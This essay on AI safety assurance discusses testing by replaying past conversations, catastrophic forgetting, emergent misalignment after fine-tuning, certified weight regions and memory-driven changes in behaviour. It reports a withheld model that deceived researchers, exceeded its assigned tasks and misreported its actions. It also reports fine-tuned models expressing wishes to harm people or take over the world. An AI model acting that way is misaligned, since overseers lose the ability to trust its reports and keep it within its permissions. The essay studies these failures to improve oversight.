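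To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations with users. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This weakens the objection that users change too quickly for any test to be representative, at least for successive models in one series. Williams and colleagues caution that a sudden jump in what models can do might change users' questions much more.

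Simulation is harder for agents, because a replayed agent cannot safely edit real files or send real messages. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, a model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones did no better than chance. Outsiders face another difficulty, since they don't have OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

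According to OpenAI, replaying past conversations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ten million requests a day, a failure just below that threshold would occur about 50 times daily. Combining replay with methods for estimating rare failures could help, and Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and then correcting the estimate for that bias. But old conversations contain few attempts to exploit abilities that only the new model has.

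### Tests that change decisions

Despite these problems, developers do act on test results. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) describes a model that could exceed a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done.

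Failing a test is often more informative than passing one. If models tend to behave better when they recognise a test, a model that deceives its testers anyway is a serious concern, and OpenAI did not need a precise failure rate to justify its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The case does not show that the tests would have caught a model that behaved well only during testing. Because GPT-6.1 Astra was not released, no one will learn how often it would have deceived ordinary users.

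In another OpenAI case, test results were more closely linked to behaviour in use. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour when staff used it again. So tests that closely resemble real failures can be a useful guide, though OpenAI could only build these tests after the failures had happened.

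Developers could settle the question most directly by publishing forecasts of failure rates before each release and the actual rates afterwards, as OpenAI has begun to do. The forecasts should be final before release, and people should check a sample of the grader's verdicts, including those on replies it did not flag. Several companies would need to do this over several releases, including at least one with major new abilities. If the forecasts were regularly more accurate than assuming no change, and their largest errors stayed within a factor of two or three, developers could reasonably rely on them for common failures. If models repeatedly passed their tests but then misbehaved ten times as often as predicted, a clean test result should count for very little in a safety case. This record would take years to accumulate for a failure expected once in a billion requests, and nobody should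 wait for the comparison before addressing the most catastrophic failures.

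## Whether evidence survives when a model changes

Evidence about one version of a model is useful for the next only if there is a good reason to expect the two to behave alike. For neural networks, nearly identical weights are not enough of a reason.

### Why small updates can have large effects

Suppose the runway detector calculates the margin between "runway" and "road" by multiplying 10,000 numbers by 10,000 weights and adding up the products. For one picture, all the numbers are 0.5 and the margin is 2. If an update moves every weight up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the margin typically moves by about 0.05. But if every change lowers the margin, it falls by

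$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.5 = 5$$

to −3, and the detector answers "road". The two updates are equally large.

Training is more like the second case, because it moves the weights together to improve the answers on the current examples, regardless of the effect on pictures missing from those examples. This can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, describe as the abrupt loss of an old task when a network learns a new one. It happens because training on the new task changes weights that were important for the old one.

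Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed *elastic weight consolidation*, which instead discourages changes to weights that mattered for the old task. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $F_i$ is an estimate of each weight's importance to the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on altered images of handwritten digits that this greatly reduces forgetting and makes learning the new task slightly less efficient. But the penalty sets no limit on how far a weight can move. If the new data pull hard enough, the weight will move anyway.

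### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

A language model can lose its safety training in a similar way. Companies often *fine-tune* a finished model, training it a little further on their own examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even harmless, commonly used datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful ones did. An airline that fine-tuned its assistant on old maintenance records would run this risk without intending any harm.

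In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions that the original researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

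Later studies agree that the effect exists but disagree about how common it is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code, and had them complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in only one run, although just the random seed had changed, so repeating the same training on the same data can produce a model that behaves differently.

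Schreiber and Goldstein consider the problem avoidable because the models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, developers could have stopped training with at least 90 per cent of the task learned and no statistically significant misalignment. But a test of 720 completions can miss a small effect. Qwen3-235B, one of the two consistently affected models, also behaved much like its fully trained version under hostile prompts, even when training had stopped early.

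In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. On a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 is the worst possible result, the average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more affected. The two results are partly compatible, because Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because, given its unusual design, the fine-tuning method left much of the network untouched.

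The training data can matter more than the model. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42 per cent after training on medical data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Superficial features of the data also have an effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an initial finding that a few good examples quickly cured a misaligned model. The finding was largely an artefact of response length, and once the researchers corrected for it, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly.

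These disputes concern how often fine-tuning goes wrong. The problem for assurance is that nobody can yet reliably predict the outcome from a description of the update. Inspecting the new data is not a sufficient check either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model could become misaligned too, even after researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

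A quick retest may also miss the damage. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that scored the same on the eight original questions, and found that 68 per cent of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that three common remedies reduce misalignment but leave some that appears only in certain contexts, including harmless ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Testers might use this to decide which questions to repeat first.

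### Updates with a guarantee

Developers could avoid much of this retesting if they knew in advance which weights were acceptable. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define a *locally invariant domain* as a connected region of possible weights, containing the current ones, in which every model meets a specification. If $\phi$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a region $T$ qualifies when

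$$\text{average of } \phi(w', x, y) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } w' \in T,$$

where the average is over inputs $x$ with right answers $y$, and $\delta$ is the permitted error rate. Training can then propose any update. If the new weights fall outside the region, the method moves them to the nearest point inside it.

For example, a detector might have one weight $w$ and report a runway whenever $wx$ is at least 3, where $x$ is a number that summarises the picture. The specification requires the right answer for a runway with $x = 3$ and a road with $x = 0.9$. The detector gets the runway right if $w$ is at least 1, and the road right if $w$ is below about 3.33. A tool with slightly loose bounds might prove that the specification holds for $w$ in [1, 3]. If training on new pictures then raised $w$ to 3.4, the detector would report the road as a runway, because $0.9 \times 3.4 = 3.06$.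 The method cuts the weight back to 3, so the detector still gets both pictures right.

With elastic weight consolidation, the outcome depends on how strongly the penalty and the new data each pull on the weight. Suppose the old weight is 2 and the two pulls are equally strong, so that the weight settles halfway between 2 and the value the new data favour. If the new data favour 3.4, the weight settles at 2.7, which is safe. If they favour 5, it settles at 3.5 and the detector fails on the road.

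However, the guarantee limits what the detector can learn. If the new data include a runway with $x = 1.2$, the detector can learn to recognise it, because any weight of 2.5 or more is enough. Recognising a runway with $x = 0.95$ requires a weight of about 3.16. That weight would be safe, but it lies outside the region the tool could prove safe, so the detector can never learn to recognise this runway.

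Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give each weight in a network its own interval. They use interval bound propagation, with ranges for both the weights and each layer's outputs, to search for the largest region of weight values whose bounds still meet the specification. For a sequence of tasks, they allow only weight values that lie in every task's region. This shared region can only shrink as tasks are added, unless they keep some old data and calculate a new region.

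If developers fix a region of weights, then draw 29,956 new approaches and prove that every set of weights in the region handles all of them correctly, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that no version in the region has a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 approaches. They could then release any number of these versions without another test, as long as the conditions of use stayed the same. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a more general statistical correction, which would need about 150 million examples to support the same claim.

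Their experiments are much more modest. One network learned to recognise handwritten digits in five stages, two digits at a time. It had only two small convolutional layers, the kind used for images, and a final layer. The method was competitive with elastic weight consolidation and other standard approaches, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy on earlier digits. In the two harder versions of the task, accuracy fell for all methods over successive stages. For photographs, the researchers updated only the last part of a larger network.

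Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also applied the method to text. Language models from five providers converted posts into embeddings, and a single layer classified these as hate speech or not. The researchers trained this layer on one dataset, then updated it on each of five others. The restriction sometimes reduced accuracy slightly on the new dataset, but the method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the old one. The language models stayed frozen throughout, although the researchers describe this as fine-tuning foundation models. The output was also only one of two labels, so the experiment does not show that anyone can certify an update to a model that writes answers.

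A large region may also be of little use, because the search tends to widen the intervals of weights that have little influence, which enlarges the region but barely changes what the model does. In a test with two sets of digits, accuracy on the second set was 20 per cent. It rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used a sample of the second set to choose which weights to leave free, and froze the other 82.5 per cent of the weights. Without that sample, the best result was 39 per cent. Developers therefore need a fairly good idea of what the model will have to learn, as they do when they write a change plan for the FDA.

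### Certified updates for an agent that acts

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to reinforcement learning. In one of its two test environments, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. The researchers list every square from which some move could lead into a hole, and mark which moves are safe. They calculate a region of weights in which the agent's preferred move is safe on every listed square. When the agent trains on a second lake with holes in different places, the method brings the agent's weights back into the region after each step.

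To prove this, the tool adds up the probabilities that the network gives to the safe moves. If three of the four moves are safe and their total exceeds three-quarters, the unsafe move has a probability below one-quarter and at least one safe move has a probability above one-quarter, so the agent will not prefer the unsafe move.

These are the averages over ten training runs on a four-by-four lake:

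| Method | Old lake: dangerous squares with a safe move | Old lake: trips without an accident | New lake: trips that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the other environment, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. Agents trained with all three methods completed every trip in the old setting without an accident. But those trained with the two methods that offer no guarantee would have made an unsafe move in about 7 per cent of the dangerous situations. The trips did not reach those situations, so counting accidents alone would have shown no difference between the methods.

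The guarantee requires a finite list of situations, and the largest lake was only eight by eight. On that lake, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of deep networks to become effectively frozen, because small changes there greatly affect the final bounds. For a large language model, the provable region might be too small for any useful learning.

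A certified region also does not cover hazards missing from the original specification. SafeAdapt's guarantee covers the holes in the old lake but not those in the new one. If the runway detector's specification does not mention drones on the runway, every version in the region could miss them. An update to fix this might even need weights outside the region, in which case the method would block it.

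### The cost of starting again

Without a certified region, developers have to repeat the tests for each new version. The fleet of 100 aircraft in the earlier example needed 75 days for roughly 30,000 approaches, so it could test fewer than five updates a year if it tested them one at a time. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) explained that current practice would require developers to repeat the whole AMLAS process after any retraining, and proposed making the work proportionate to the change.

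In one scheme, developers list the assumptions in the original safety case that could stop being true. A speech recogniser trained on adult voices, for example, needs a monitor that detects children's voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developers want an improvement, experts judge which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may decide to restrict the system's use without retraining it. If they retrain it, they freeze as much of the network as they can and repeat only the affected parts of the assurance process.

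For a runway detector retrained on additional winter pictures, the evidence might divide as follows:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and target failure rate | Still valid if the use is the same |
| Checks on the labels of old pictures | Still valid |
| Argument that the data are balanced | Needs revision, because the proportions have changed |
| Test results and robustness proofs | No longer valid, unless a proof also covers the new weights |
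| Proof that a separate guard is safe whatever the detector's output | Still valid |

Freezing part of the network probably preserves less safety evidence than it seems to. If the first 20 layers stay the same, the evidence about them still holds, but a new final layer can change the model's answer for every picture. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly re-assuring a model that learns incrementally, or guidance on choosing among new data, new labels and a narrower use.

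Comparing the two versions could save more work. The new detector can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two give different answers. Developers could run both on 30,000 recorded approaches, and if they disagreed on 40, experts would have to judge only those. If the new version was right on all 40, new failures would occur on at most one approach in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Adding this to the old version's limit of one in 10,000 gives a limit of two in 10,000 for the new version. But the limit rises with each update, and after ten it would be 11 in 10,000, so the developers would still need a full test from time to time.

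Other researchers want to keep the safety case itself up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found maintaining safety cases to be largely manual, costly and prone to error. The paper proposes a safety case that links each claim to its evidence, to the monitors that check the claim in use, and to the estimated cost of replacing that evidence. The system reopens a claim if confidence in it falls below a set level, such as 0.95. After an update, an analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Zheng and colleagues similarly want the written assumptions about each learned component to be versioned and updated along with the model, its data and the evidence from use.

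Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes another. When the results of one verification tool change, their software rewrites the corresponding arguments, but people still have to link the other tool's results by hand. The robot's controller follows explicit rules, so engineers can trace which claims depend on which rule. But retraining a neural network might affect any claim about its behaviour, so an accurate analysis would mark most of those claims "uncertain", and the software would reduce the paperwork but not the testing.

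### Changes that leave the weights alone

All of this assumes that a model changes only when its weights do. None of the leading developers seems to let a widely used chat model keep training while people use it, so by the FAA's distinction these models are "learned" and not "learning". Yet the airline's assistant may behave differently in June than it did in January, even with the same weights.

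Suppose the assistant keeps notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the context of each new question. If $f$ is the frozen model, $x$ the engineer's question and $m_t$ the stored notes on day $t$, the engineer is using the function

$$g_t(x) = f(x, m_t).$$

The function $f$ stays the same, but $g_t$ can change every day. If a note in memory records someone's mistaken remark that a certain bolt needs 90 newton metres, the assistant may repeat the error just as if it had learned it in training. Testers who used an empty memory measured only $g_0$.

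Context can also change a model's general conduct. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Afonin and colleagues, who put examples in a model's context without training it. Examples from medicine or security led to misaligned answers at rates of 2 to 17 per cent, while examples of insecure code had no such effect. The experiments were designed to cause misalignment, so ordinary notes may do much less harm. But the results show that a model's behaviour can change in ways testers would want to know about, even when its weights stay frozen.

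The system can also change through its tools and instructions. If the airline replaces the assistant's search program, the same question may bring up a different page of the manual. If it lets the assistant order parts as well as recommend them, the same wrong answer has worse consequences. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and vehicles, says that changes to software, tools, human behaviour and the scope of the task can alter both ability and risk. It concludes that evidence for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change".

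There are still good reasons to treat weights separately from stored notes. People can read a note, trace it to a conversation and delete it, but nobody can find the wrong torque value among billions of weights. A bad note may also affect only one customer. These advantages depend on how the memory is designed, because long summaries that the model writes are harder to check than a short table of facts.

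A better rule might be to approve a configuration, made up of the weights, standing instructions, tools and permitted memory contents. Testing every possible memory is impractical, since even 40 notes that may each be present or absent give about a trillion combinations. The developers could instead test the assistant with many memories drawn from actual use, and a memory update would need no new approval if the result was still the kind of memory they had tested. These tests would support a statistical claim about likely memories and would not cover one written by an attacker.

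Some guarantees survive both kinds of change. Emde and colleagues' domain certificate limits off-topic responses regardless of the large model's weights or context. Developers could retrain the large model or fill its memory with anything, and the limit would still hold as long as they did not change the small guide model or the acceptance rule.

### How to find out what carries over

Developers with a long history of updates could test proportionate assurance now. Before each new release, one team would mark the claims in the old safety case that it expected to remain true. Another team would then test the new version from scratch, without seeing those predictions. If 300 independently sampled predictions were all correct, developers could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of such predictions were wrong. That might be good enough for an advisory tool. If claims marked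 "still valid" often failed, authorities would be right to insist on a full test every time.

Certified updates need a harder test, in which researchers certify a region for all the weights of a text-generating language model, using a specification that experts accept, and then teach the model something useful while keeping its weights inside the region. A result for a model with a few hundred million parameters would go far beyond the published experiments. If the provable region shrank to almost nothing as models grew, the method would remain useful mainly for small controllers and final layers.

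To find out whether a safety approval should cover only a model's weights, a developer could run the same tests on one frozen model with an empty memory, with memories from six months of real use, and with successive versions of its tools. It could then compare how much the failure rates changed with how much they change between two releases of the model. If the memory or the tools changed the rates as much as a new release did, an approval that covered only the weights would miss much of the risk.
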